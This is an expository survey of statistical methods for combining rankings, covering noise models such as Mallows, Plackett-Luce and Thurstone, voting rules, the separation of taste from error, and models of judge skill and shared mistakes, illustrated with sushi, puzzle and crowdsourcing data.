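Choosing the most common ranking can work badly even with only four items. *Rank Aggregation and Belief Revision Dynamics* (Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations with between 5 and 100 judges, each of whom gave the true order with probability 0.1. When the wrong orders were all equally likely, choosing the most common ranking was the best method and Borda was the worst. When the probability of a wrong order was inversely proportional to its distance from the truth, choosing the most common ranking was much worse than the other methods and didn't improve as judges were added.

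That second case satisfies the conditions of the limit theorem, so the theorem's guarantee holds. But the true order has a probability of 10 percent and each of the three orders next to it has about 9.5 percent, so it would take tens of thousands of judges to tell them apart reliably. The guarantee therefore doesn't help someone with a hundred votes.

Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, use no probabilities. They assume only that the average distance between the votes and the true order is at most t. Any order that meets this limit could be the true one, and their rule returns the order whose greatest distance from any of these possible true orders is smallest.

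If the judges in the five-judge example get at most 1.2 pairs wrong on average, three orders are possible. These are A B C, B A C and B C A, with average distances of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 from the judges' rankings. B A C is one swap from each of the other two, which are two swaps from each other. The rule therefore picks B A C, as Borda does, although Kemeny picks A B C.

The result is never more than 2t from the truth, because any two candidate rankings are each within t of the votes on average and so are at most 2t apart. If the cap is set too low, the guarantee weakens to four times the true average error. Kemeny also stays within twice the true average error and needs no cap, so any advantage of the new rule must come from its performance on typical votes.

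On the puzzle and dots rankings, the new rule made significantly smaller errors than eleven other rules, including Borda, Kemeny and plurality. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because Procaccia and colleagues set the rule's cap for each set of votes to the actual average error. They had calculated this from the correct answer, which the other rules didn't use. The new rule still did better when the cap was moderately too high, but not reliably when it was too low. Someone who has run similar tasks before might be able to guess a suitable cap. This was also a new analysis of the same votes, so it doesn't show whether Borda would do poorly again with other people and other questions.

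If only the noise level of a Mallows model is uncertain, a simpler option is to return more than one item. Elkind and Shah describe a rule whose set of winners always contains the most likely best item, whatever the value of p. For the five judges, the set would have to include both A and B, so someone who needs a single winner would still have to choose one from it.

*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) studies Mallows votes when some have been corrupted. It proves that asking each voter about only a few items leaves an unavoidable error that grows with the square root of the number of items. Complete rankings make it possible to avoid that growth. So the short ballots that worked well on Mechanical Turk could be a poor choice when some voters are malicious and the list is long.

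*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes a method that asks people to predict how others will vote as well as to vote themselves. It favours answers that are more common than voters predicted. If 40 percent of voters answer "no" but voters expected only 25 percent to do so, "no" wins even though it is the minority answer. This method recovered true rankings better than a range of conventional rules. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) reports the same advantage over Borda, maximin and others when each person ranks only some of the items. However, the method requires an extra question for every voter, and these comparisons don't show which rule is best when only rankings are available.

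### Letting the votes choose the rule

If no rule is best everywhere, an analyst could use the data to choose one. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the voters at random into two groups, applying each candidate rule to both groups, and measuring how far apart the two results are. The analyst repeats this over many splits and uses the rule with the smallest average disagreement, without needing a noise model or the true order.

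The method can choose plurality when plurality is the right rule. Berker and colleagues prove that if first places give a clear order and all the lower places are evenly shuffled, then with enough copies of the votes their method will choose plurality from any finite set of rules that give points for position. Rules that use the lower places pick up random patterns, which differ between the two groups. No method that chooses the rule with the most satisfying result for voters, by a fixed measure of each voter's satisfaction, has this property.

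In simulations with 100 voters and 100 items, where each voter ranked ten, Kemeny was both the most consistent and the most accurate rule for Mallows votes, as was a Plackett-Luce fit for Plackett-Luce votes. Kemeny did less well on real human rankings. Astronomers who apply for time on ALMA, a large array of radio telescopes in Chile, each rank ten of one another's proposals. In two rounds with more than 1,600 proposals each, Borda and Plackett-Luce were similarly consistent, and Kemeny was notably less consistent. Computing limits may explain part of the gap, since Berker and colleagues had to stop the search for each Kemeny order after 15 minutes.

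They also examined 25 American local elections. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave exactly the same order for both groups in every split they tried, but it wasn't the same rule each time.

Choosing a rule this way has drawbacks. When voters move an item up, the method may switch to a different rule that puts the item lower. Each test also uses only half the voters, and the rule that is most stable with ten voters may not be the best one for twenty. The most serious drawback is that the test measures consistency rather than accuracy. If most judges share a misconception, both groups will repeat it, and a rule that reliably reproduces the mistake will look better than one that sometimes avoids it.

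## Differences of taste and errors of perception

Two people may rank the same items differently because they want different things or because one of them has made a mistake. A diner who ranks sea urchin last because she hates it is expressing a preference, while a worker who thinks a picture of 203 dots contains more dots than a picture of 206 has made an error. In *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, Mao and colleagues call these two sources of disagreement population preference and imperfect perception, and describe both with the same statistical model.

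As Young argued, the aim in combining rankings should be a fair compromise when people disagree because their tastes differ, but the best estimate of the true order when they disagree because they make mistakes.

### What one ranking per person can't show

Suppose 100 people compare A with B once each, and 70 of them choose A. At least three kinds of population would produce this result.

| Population | People who really favour A | Chance of a wrong answer | Expected share choosing A | Same answer if asked twice |
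|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste only | 70% | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| Error only | 100% | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| Both | 80% | 17% | 70% | 72% |

In all three populations, a person picked at random chooses A with probability 0.7. If each person answers only once, any set of answers therefore has the same probability in all three, and no analysis of those answers can distinguish the populations. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the 70 percent more precise.

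The same argument works for full rankings. In the earlier Mallows example with p = 2/3, the ranking A B C has probability 8/21, B A C has probability 4/21, and so on. If these were instead the fractions of a population who sincerely preferred each ranking, and nobody made mistakes, one ranking from each person would look exactly like the model's output. So even a perfect fit of the Mallows model is no evidence that anyone made an error.

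This ambiguity affects every random utility model. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) list three interpretations of the random part: errors in perceiving the options, tastes that fluctuate, and differences between people. They also show that choices alone don't reveal which option has the higher average score without an assumption about the shape of the noise. Most people might slightly prefer x while a few strongly prefer y, which could give y the higher average. Response times can help because people take longer over close decisions. If the people who choose y are slow, they probably don't prefer it by much. But response times can't show whether the variation comes from error or from taste.

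Repeated judgments can separate the three populations in the table (see its last column), provided that people don't just remember their first answer. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) gives a more general result for a population with several types of people, each with its own choice probabilities. Under certain conditions, data from several choice occasions are enough to recover each type's share of the population and how noisily its members choose, except in coincidental cases.

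Analysts can learn much more from several answers by the same person, as experiments on risk show. Researchers often ask people to choose between a safer and a riskier gamble, and separately to say what a gamble is worth to them. The safer gamble tends to do better in the choices than in the valuations, and many researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that stable preferences can also produce this gap if people differ and one method is noisier than the other. They examined 424 experiments in which the same people had given both kinds of answer. Using only the overall percentages, they could reject stable preferences in 12 percent of the experiments. When they linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, they rejected stability in about 80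 percent of the 84 groups into which they had sorted the data. The second test also assumes that tastes and noise follow normal distributions, which may account for some of the rejections.

Asking a person to repeat a judgment separates what is stable in them from what changes, but this is not the same as separating taste from error. Someone who misjudges the same picture every time looks like someone with an unusual taste, and someone whose taste depends on their mood looks careless.

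A known true order avoids this problem, but questions of taste don't have one. If everyone is trying to rank objects by weight, every departure from the true order is an error, whether or not the person would repeat it. The *BayesMallows* software (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2019) includes a data set of this kind. It contains twelve people's rankings of twenty potatoes by weight, judged by eye, another twelve rankings made after holding the potatoes, and the correct order.

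### A separate spread for each item

The model that Mao and colleagues use for both kinds of disagreement is the *normal random utility model*. It is Thurstone's model without the assumption of equal noise. Each item has a mean score μ and a spread σ, the standard deviation of the scores that different judges give it. The probability for a pair is

P(A above B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

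so a gap in means counts for less when either item has a wide spread. Suppose A has mean 1 and spread 0.5, B has mean 0 and spread 0.5, and U has mean 0 and spread 2.

| Pair | Gap in means | Combined spread | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 1 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| A above U | 1 | 2.06 | 0.69 |
| B above U | 0 | 2.06 | 0.50 |

The Plackett-Luce model can't produce these numbers. If B and U tie, they have equal weights, so A must beat both equally often. The Mallows model can't produce them either, because two items tie only if every ranking is equally likely.

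The wide spread also affects the combined ranking. Half the judges prefer B to U, and a fitted normal model would rate the two equally. But U comes first for about 31 percent of judges and B for only about 5 percent, so plurality puts U well ahead. The Borda count also puts U well ahead, with an average of 0.81 points per judge against 0.58 for B, because U beats A more often than B does.

Like the simpler models, this model cannot represent majority cycles. It also assumes that noise is independent across items, so a judge's score for one item doesn't help predict that judge's score for another. Finally, the model does not explain why an item has a wide spread. U could be a food that people either love or hate, or a picture that everyone finds hard to judge.

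### Fitting the model by simulation

The Plackett-Luce model has a simple formula for the probability of a ranking, but the normal model doesn't. For ten items, the normal model's probability is an integral over ten unknown scores, restricted to the region where the scores fall in the order given by the ranking. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) avoids computing this integral directly by using Monte Carlo expectation maximisation.

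The idea is that estimation would be easy if the judges' scores were visible. An item's mean would be the average of its scores, and its spread would be their standard deviation. Since only the rankings are visible, the computer simulates the scores:

1. It starts with a guess at every item's mean and spread.
2. For each judge, it simulates scores that match the judge's ranking. It picks one item at a time and redraws its score from that item's bell curve, allowing only values between the scores of the items just above and just below it. If a judge ranked A U B and the current scores of A and B are 1.2 and −0.1, the new score for U must lie between those two numbers. Many such draws give an average score for each item.
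3. It uses the simulated scores from all the judges to calculate new means and spreads, then returns to step 2.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that if the spreads are fixed in advance, the likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck, and the estimates stay finite under the same condition as in the Plackett-Luce model. When the method estimates the spreads as well, these guarantees no longer hold, and the result may not be the best fit. The method is also slow. On votes for fifteen candidates, it took about 13 seconds per ballot, or about an hour for 280 ballots.

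They tested the full model, with spreads estimated, by fitting it to a small random sample of rankings and calculating how probable it made 100 others. When fitted to 50 sushi rankings, it clearly beat the Plackett-Luce model, making each new ranking about 1.5 times as probable on average. With only ten rankings, the Plackett-Luce model did better on average, but the results varied too much between samples to support a conclusion. The extra flexibility is useful only if there are enough data to estimate the spreads.

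### Sushi, puzzles and dots

The sushi rankings come from a survey in Japan by Toshihiro Kamishima, in which 5,000 people ranked the same ten kinds of sushi. Researchers on rankings have used them ever since. Mao and colleagues fitted the Mallows, Plackett-Luce and normal models to all 5,000 rankings. For each of the 45 pairs, they compared how often each model predicted that people would rank one kind above the other with how often people did. The Mallows model's predictions were systematically too high for some pairs and too low for others. The Plackett-Luce model's predictions were also off by significant amounts, and the normal model's were much closer.

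In the fitted normal model, fatty tuna is clearly first and cucumber roll clearly last. Fatty tuna beats ordinary tuna, which comes second, 69 percent of the time. Tuna beats third-placed shrimp only 55 percent of the time, and many neighbouring pairs in the middle of the ranking are close to even. Sea urchin has the widest spread because people disagree strongly about it, while tuna roll has the narrowest because its support is moderate but steady.

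When people split about evenly over the order of two items in the middle of a list, they may hardly care which one they get, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. Jiang and Nicholls (2024), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, raise a third possibility, that some pairs have no underlying order. Their example is a university department in which neither the administrator nor the deputy head manages the other, so a ranking by authority can put either one first.

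For the puzzles and dots, Mao and colleagues reused the Mechanical Turk rankings from their experiment on voting rules. Both tasks have a true order, so the spreads here measure error. At all four levels of difficulty, people found it harder to compare two puzzles that were far from the solution than two that were close to it. For example, it is easier to tell a 7-move puzzle from a 10-move puzzle than a 13-move puzzle from a 16-move puzzle.

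With the dot pictures, by contrast, workers were about equally accurate on all neighbouring pairs at the easier levels, as one would expect when every picture has roughly 200 dots. At the hardest level, where neighbours differed by only three dots, comparisons in the middle of the order were the least certain. The sushi rankings were also clear at the extremes and uncertain in the middle, although the cause there was presumably differences of taste.

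The spreads varied less from item to item in these two tasks than in the sushi data. Errors may generally produce more even noise than tastes do, but one set of preferences and two sets of judgments are too few to show it.

Mao and colleagues argue that overfitting can't explain the normal model's success on the sushi data, because the model has only 20 parameters for 5,000 rankings. Their argument is convincing but limited, because they judged the fit mainly from plots of the data used to fit the models and reported no held-out test. The small test by Azari Soufiani and colleagues is therefore better evidence that the extra spreads improve prediction. The improvement probably comes from letting the spreads differ rather than from the normal curve's shape, since equal-spread normal noise gives almost the same pairwise probabilities as Plackett-Luce.

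It is less certain what the spreads mean. At each level of difficulty, the 800 rankings came from 40 different sets of puzzles or pictures, and the model treated, for example, the picture with the fewest dots in each set as the same item. If one of these pictures looked unusually crowded to everyone, it would widen the estimated spread even if all the workers who saw it agreed. The spread therefore combines differences between workers with differences between pictures. Assumptions about noise can also change a study's conclusions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study of choices under risk in which more complicated theories did better than the standard one when noise was assumed to be equal, but not when it was assumed to be unequal.

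The study also can't show that human rankings differ from other ranking data, because all three data sets came from people. Testing that would require fitting the same models to sports results or search-engine lists. A wide spread might be as necessary for modeling a racing driver who either wins or crashes as it is for sea urchin.

### Groups with different central orders

Disagreement about sea urchin can also be explained with a *mixture model*, which divides the population into groups, each with its own central order and its own noise. The probability of a ranking is the average of its probabilities in the groups, weighted by group size. In a mixture of two Mallows models, for instance, sea urchin might be near the top of one group's central order and at the bottom of the other's.

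Groups with different tastes can produce results very similar to those of a wide spread. Suppose 42 percent of people prefer A B U, 31 percent prefer U A B, 19 percent prefer A U B and 8 percent prefer B A U, and nobody makes mistakes. Then A beats B 92 percent of the time, A beats U 69 percent of the time, and B and U tie. These are the same percentages as in the normal model's example, although U has no noise here.

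Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, fitted Mallows mixtures to the sushi rankings. Their method alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each group and updating each group's approximate Kemeny order, size and noise level. They used 3,500 rankings for fitting and tested different numbers of groups on other rankings, where six groups did best.

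| Share of people | First choice | Place of sea urchin | Place of salmon roe | Place of cucumber roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Fatty tuna | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 16% | Fatty tuna | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 17% | Sea urchin | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 17% | Fatty tuna | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 18% | Fatty tuna | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 15% | Shrimp | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Sea urchin is first or second for about half the population and last for the other half. A single wide bell curve can also put an item at the top or bottom of many rankings, so this split doesn't prove that there are distinct groups. In the example with A, B and U, a single population puts U last half the time, first 31 percent of the time, and in the middle only about 20 percent.

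Preferences for salmon roe are better evidence that people fall into groups with different tastes. Lu and Boutilier note that people who like sea urchin tend to like salmon roe too, and the table shows this for every group but one. The normal model can't reproduce this link because it draws the two scores independently. Checking pairwise frequencies, as Mao and colleagues did, would miss the problem because it treats each pair separately and doesn't measure which preferences occur together in the same person.

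The number of groups is less clear. Sørensen and colleagues refitted the sushi data with a different measure of distance and settled on five groups, though they admitted that the choice was "not clear-cut". An earlier analysis, *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014), had used six, but Sørensen and colleagues report that a software bug affected its results. The division in taste still looks real, because the five groups differ sharply over sea urchin, which is second in two of them and last in the other three.

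A mixture model doesn't remove the ambiguity between taste and error, either. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, note that a mixture with enough groups and little enough noise can approximate any distribution of rankings. At the extreme, the model is again a taste-only population, in which every ranking has its own group and nobody makes mistakes. Lu and Boutilier's six groups are far from that extreme. Their noise levels imply that a member of a group agrees with its central order on a neighbouring pair only 57 to 62 percent of the time. The disagreements could come from carelessness, or from finer differences in taste that six groups are too few to capture.

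Groups can also arise from errors. Some of the puzzle workers judged by eye and a few wrote code, so a mixture model might well find two groups even though there was only one right answer.

Facts about the judges can help to show whether a group's rankings differ from others because of taste or error. Kamishima recorded where people grew up, because he thought that regional background strongly influences taste in food. *Clustered Mallows Model* (2024) uses this information to select the 280 people who had lived longest in Tohoku, in northern Japan, before the age of 15. If rankings differ between regions by more than chance, taste is the likely reason, since slips of attention have no obvious connection to where someone grew up. *Generalized Random Utility Models with Multiple Types* also uses data about individuals to sort them into types.

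Giving each group its own normal random utility model combines the two approaches. In *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models*, Zhao, Villamil and Xia (2018) fitted such mixtures to rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. By standard measures that penalise extra parameters, the mixtures fitted better than a single normal model, a single Plackett-Luce model or a mixture of Plackett-Luce models. This suggests that neither unequal spreads nor groups are enough alone, although such measures are only a substitute for testing on new rankings.

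The choice of model also affects the combined ranking. Mao and colleagues' normal model puts tuna and shrimp directly after fatty tuna. Feng and Tang use a variant of the Mallows model that gives more weight to disagreements near the top of the list, and their single central order puts sea urchin second. An item that many people love does well under a method that emphasises first places, even if many others hate it. None of Lu and Boutilier's six groups puts sea urchin anywhere from third to ninth, so most positions for it in a single ranking would suit none of the groups.

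## Judges of unequal skill and mistakes that judges share

When a question has a right answer, some judges know more than others or work harder at it, like the few puzzle workers who wrote code. Borda, Kemeny and plurality still give every judge equal weight.

Giving every judge an equal vote can waste a lot of knowledge. Suppose six people say which of two cities is larger. One of them gets such questions right 90 percent of the time and picks A. The other five are each right 60 percent of the time, and all pick B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and people make mistakes independently, the first person's answer multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the other answers multiplies the odds for B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so together the five multiply them by about 7.6. Although A lost the vote five to one, it is still slightly more likely to be right, with a probability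 of 54 percent.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Each judge's vote should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the judge is right, so someone who guesses has a weight of zero. The expert's weight is 2.20, and the other five have 0.41 each, or 2.03 together. If one more person as skilled as they are joined their side, B would win.

The same weights work for whole rankings. If every judge follows a Mallows model with a different p, the most likely order is the one with the smallest weighted sum of Kendall tau distances to the judges' rankings. In the five-judge example, the Kemeny rule picks A B C, the ranking given by three of the judges. But if those three have a p of 0.6, a p of 0.65 for the two who say B C A is enough to make B C A win.

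### Inferring skill from agreement

An analyst rarely knows how skilled the judges are. But if judges make mistakes independently, the analyst can work out their skill from how often they agree, without knowing the correct answers. Suppose three people answer a long series of yes-or-no questions and are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time. The first agrees with each of the others on 58 percent of the questions, and the two weaker ones agree with each other on 52 percent. These percentages fit only two sets of skills, the true one and one in which the three are right 10, 40 and 40 percent of the time. The analyst can rule out the second by assuming that the judges are mostly better than chance.

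*A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (Lee, Steyvers and Miller, 2014) applies this idea to full rankings. It uses Thurstone's model but gives each person's noise its own spread, whereas the normal random utility model gives each item its own. If two items' scores are one unit apart, someone with a spread of 0.5 orders them correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for someone with a spread of 2.

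The computer estimates all the scores and spreads together. The order of the scores is the combined ranking, and a small spread indicates expertise. Ten items can be ordered in so many ways that several people are unlikely to give nearly the same order by chance. The model fits such a cluster by placing the items in roughly that order and giving the people in it narrow spreads, which gives their rankings more influence on the result than anyone else's.

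Lee and colleagues tested the model on 23 sets of rankings by students at the University of California, Irvine. Nineteen were about general knowledge, such as the order of holidays in the year or the lengths of rivers. The other four were predictions of American football and basketball standings and of a television contest. In the longest task, 26 people put the 44 US presidents in order. They did best on the earliest and latest presidents, and many knew that Lincoln was the sixteenth without knowing who came just before or after him. Each person's estimated spread had a correlation of 0.95 with the Kendall tau distance between their ranking and the true order. Across all the tasks, the combined ranking was typically better than 80 or 90 percent of the individual ones.

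People's opinions of their own knowledge are much less informative. In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks* (Lee, Steyvers and colleagues, 2012), 70 students rated their knowledge of each topic before ranking the items, and rated their confidence afterwards. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy.

| Task | Knowledge, rated before | Confidence, rated after | Inferred skill |
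|---|---|---|---|
| US holidays by date | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Countries by land area | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Presidents by term | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| World cities by population | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Football standings (prediction) | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The correlations in the last column are a little less impressive than they look. A person's inferred skill depends mostly on how close their ranking is to the combined one, and if the combined ranking is nearly right, this is almost the same as how close they are to the truth. A high correlation is therefore mainly a sign that the group did well. The correlation is lower for world cities, where people found the question hard.

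The weighting also made only a modest difference to the combined ranking. The 2014 model usually beat the Borda count, and did so in all four prediction tasks, but Lee and colleagues describe the evidence as "far from definitive". They expect that a Borda count that gave more weight to people whose rankings were close to the group's would do about as well as their model. With dozens of judges, many independent errors cancel out even when everyone has an equal vote, so weighting may add little.

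### Skill in pairwise comparisons

Paid workers often compare items two at a time, and each worker sees only a small part of the list. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats all workers alike. In 2013 Xi Chen and colleagues proposed a crowdsourced version, CrowdBT, which *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes. It gives each worker a reliability η between 0 and 1:

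P(worker puts A above B) = η × P(A above B) + (1 − η) × P(B above A)

where the probabilities on the right come from the Bradley-Terry model. A worker with η = 1 follows that model exactly, one with η = 0.5 answers at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every answer. As *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) notes, even a fully reliable worker in this sense can get a comparison wrong, because the Bradley-Terry model itself allows for mistakes about close pairs.

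Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, instead multiply the gap in scores by an accuracy γ that differs from worker to worker. With Gumbel noise, this gives

P(worker puts A above B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s(A) − s(B))))

The two models describe different kinds of unreliable worker. The table below sets η and γ so that both workers do equally well when the gap is 1.

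| Gap in scores | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | CrowdBT, η = 0.8 | Heterogeneous Thurstone, γ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The CrowdBT worker gets a fifth of even the easiest comparisons wrong, like someone who sometimes clicks without looking. The other worker sees the items less clearly but rarely misses an obvious difference. Real workers presumably include both kinds. Jin and colleagues prefer their version because it keeps Thurstone's noisy scores and so also applies to rankings of three or more items, to which CrowdBT doesn't extend easily.

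A negative γ describes someone who deliberately reverses their answers, which can be very informative once the analyst has spotted the reversal. But changing the sign of every worker's γ and reversing the order of the items fits the data equally well. The method therefore starts by assuming that everyone is honest, which works if most workers are.

In simulations, modelling judges' skill helps a lot when their skill is very unequal. Jin and colleagues generated comparisons of 20 items by three accurate judges and six poor ones. They measured success by the *Kendall tau correlation*, the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. In one of their most unequal settings, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 0.88 and both skill models scored 0.96. When a third of the judges reversed their answers, the ordinary model fell to 0.61 and the skill models stayed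 at about 0.97. When all nine judges were equally good, the three methods did equally well.

The gains on real data were much smaller. Jin and colleagues asked 199 Mechanical Turk workers to each compare the populations of 16 pairs drawn from 15 countries. The correlation with the true order was 0.752 for the ordinary model, 0.771 for CrowdBT and 0.790 for their own model. There are only 105 possible pairs, so the models put 92, 93 and 94 of them in the right order. One of the pairs was Ethiopia and the Philippines, whose populations differed by about 0.1 million.

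They also used a larger data set from Chen's group, in which 624 workers compared the reading difficulty of 490 texts. The correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.374 with CrowdBT and 0.376 with the new model. The average worker made only about 20 comparisons, which give little evidence of any one worker's skill. For both data sets, these are each method's best results over several settings of a tuning constant, and choosing the best setting this way requires already knowing the true order.

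*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when judges differ in skill, allowing for the difference gives more precise scores, provided there are enough data, the errors are independent and the heterogeneous Thurstone model is correct. On the reading texts, the paper reports a correlation of 0.375 for the best versions of that model and 0.340 for ordinary Bradley-Terry.

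They then use the human ranking to correct a computer's estimates. Their method finds the scores that follow the human order and differ least from the computer's, measured by squared differences. In one test, 300 people judged the number of dots in 30 images, and a simple program counted the dots in damaged copies of the same images. The people's combined ranking and the program's each correlated with the truth at about 0.92, and the corrected scores reached 0.94.

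### When agreement comes from a shared mistake

All these methods treat agreement as evidence of skill, which is reasonable only if people make mistakes independently. In the earlier example, three judges were right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time. If the two weaker judges had learned their geography from the same faulty atlas, they might always give the same answer. Each could still be right 60 percent of the time and agree with the expert on 58 percent of the questions, but the calculation that recovered everyone's skill before would now rate these two as right 100 percent of the time and the expert as right 58 percent of the time. An unweighted vote would also follow the atlas, but it wouldn't involve rating the two weaker judges as experts.

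It is harder to say how often this happens. The 2014 model of Lee and colleagues did worse than a sizeable group of participants on a few tasks, including European cities by population, American football teams by Super Bowl appearances and the ten commandments. A shared misconception is the obvious explanation, but there is little direct evidence of one. *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, an earlier paper by Steyvers, Lee and colleagues, used what appear to be the same 78 students' rankings of the commandments. One of its models has a spread for each item and a separate class for people who guess at random. It put 32 percent of the students in that class, and with them set aside, its combined ranking was as good as or better than 90 percent of the individual ones. The students evidently knew enough for a good answer, so the 2014 model's poor result need not have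 come from a misconception.

In the earlier study's Super Bowl task, the Borda ranking was at distance 10 from the true order, while the two models that set guessers aside were at 15 and 16. This could happen if the people who agreed with one another were wrong in the same way. But Miller and Steyvers (2011), in *The Wisdom of Crowds with Communication*, gave the same task to a larger group of students, and the Borda ranking of their independent answers was at distance 21, close to the average of 22.5 for a random order of ten items. The simplest explanation is that most of these students knew very little about the Super Bowl, so the results varied a lot by luck.

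Lee and colleagues suggest a mixture model for when some people share a different idea of the order from the rest. In predicting basketball results, for example, people who don't follow the sport might rank teams by the size of their cities, and the model could treat them as a separate group. But the rankings don't show which group is right, and following the larger group would be a mistake if more people relied on city size than on knowledge of basketball.

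*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three answers to a programming question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A, but two general-purpose judges prefer B. A beats B in only 31 percent of the pooled comparisons, and collecting more comparisons from the same judges makes the wrong conclusion that B is better look more certain.

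Their model gives each judge a score for sensitivity to the panel's common ranking, and further scores for systematic disagreement with it. They note that sensitivity isn't the same as quality. For the programming question, the model's consensus is still B, but the model also shows that the expert consistently disagrees. A reader who knows which judge is the expert can overrule the panel.

This approach has limits when the bias is large. Yu and colleagues took four sets of comparisons of AI answers and added to each a source that always favoured certain items and made about as many comparisons as all the original judges together. On three sets, their method's ranking stayed closer to the original ranking than those of simpler models did, but its correlations with the original were only 0.17, 0.23 and 0.62. On the fourth, every method's ranking was negatively correlated with the original.

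### Asking people what others will say

If agreement can't distinguish knowledge from a common mistake, another option is to collect more information from each person. In the surprisingly popular method, each person also predicts other people's answers. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* illustrates the method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is the state's best-known city.

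Suppose that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60 percent say yes even though it isn't. The people who say yes expect 90 percent to agree with them. The 40 percent who say no know the mistake is common and expect 60 percent to make it. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60, or 78 percent. Only 60 percent say yes, so "no" is more popular than people expected, and the method picks it.

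This works because the people who know the answer also know that many others don't. If they assumed that the answer was common knowledge and expected only 10 percent to say yes, the average prediction for yes would be 58 percent. Since 60 percent actually said yes, the wrong answer would then be the surprisingly popular one. The general proof requires voters to know how votes would be distributed if each possible answer were correct. It also requires everyone who votes for an answer to think it more probable than anyone who votes for a different answer thinks it is.

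The method is harder to use with rankings because four items have 24 possible orders, and nobody can sensibly predict what percentage of people will choose each one. The 2021 study therefore collected only simple predictions, such as the most common first choice or the most common ranking, and applied the method to each pair of items separately. Two extra parameters convert these predictions into percentages.

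The experiment had 720 Mechanical Turk workers and 60 questions. Each question was about ranking four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. Even where votes and predictions were each no better than random guesses, combining them did significantly better. The results also suggest that if people have time for only one detailed answer, it may be better to ask for a prediction than a vote. But the researchers set the method's two parameters using the correct answers to 15 of the questions, so someone using the method on a new topic would also need some questions with known answers.

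Comparing every pair becomes impractical on long lists, so *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* has people vote and predict on small groups of items and then joins the results. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, report tests of this version on 12,384 responses from 1,152 people. The longer lists had 50 items, and each person saw four at a time. One rule for joining the results, *Copeland*, orders items by the number of rivals they beat. When people gave full rankings as both votes and predictions, this rule's order had a Kendall tau correlation of 0.54 with the true order, compared with 0.13 when it used votes alone. On lists of 36 items shown five at a time, the correlation in one format rose from 0.08 to 0.85.

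These are very large gains, but part of them may come from a weak starting point. With another common rule, maximin, the votes in that last format gave a correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.08, and adding predictions raised the correlation to 0.92. Hosseini and colleagues compared the method only with three rules that count everyone equally, so their tests don't show how much modeling individual skill would have improved the results from the votes alone. Also, 720 of the participants followed almost the same design as in the 2021 experiment, and if they are the same people, the evidence is not entirely new.

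The theory for rankings is also incomplete. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) acknowledges that researchers don't yet fully understand when the method finds the true ranking or how many votes and predictions it needs.

### Judges who see earlier answers

Researchers usually keep judges apart so that their errors stay independent. Miller and Steyvers tested what happens when judges see one another's work. They gave 172 students 17 tasks, each with ten items to put in order. Each student started about half the tasks from a random order. The student started the others from the previous student's final order and could change anything that looked wrong.

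The average student's ranking was at a Kendall tau distance of 14.4 from the true order when students worked alone and 9.8 when they worked in a chain. Combining the rankings with the Borda count reduced the average distance to 8.0 for the independent students and 6.8 for the chains. So losing independence improved the combined ranking on average.

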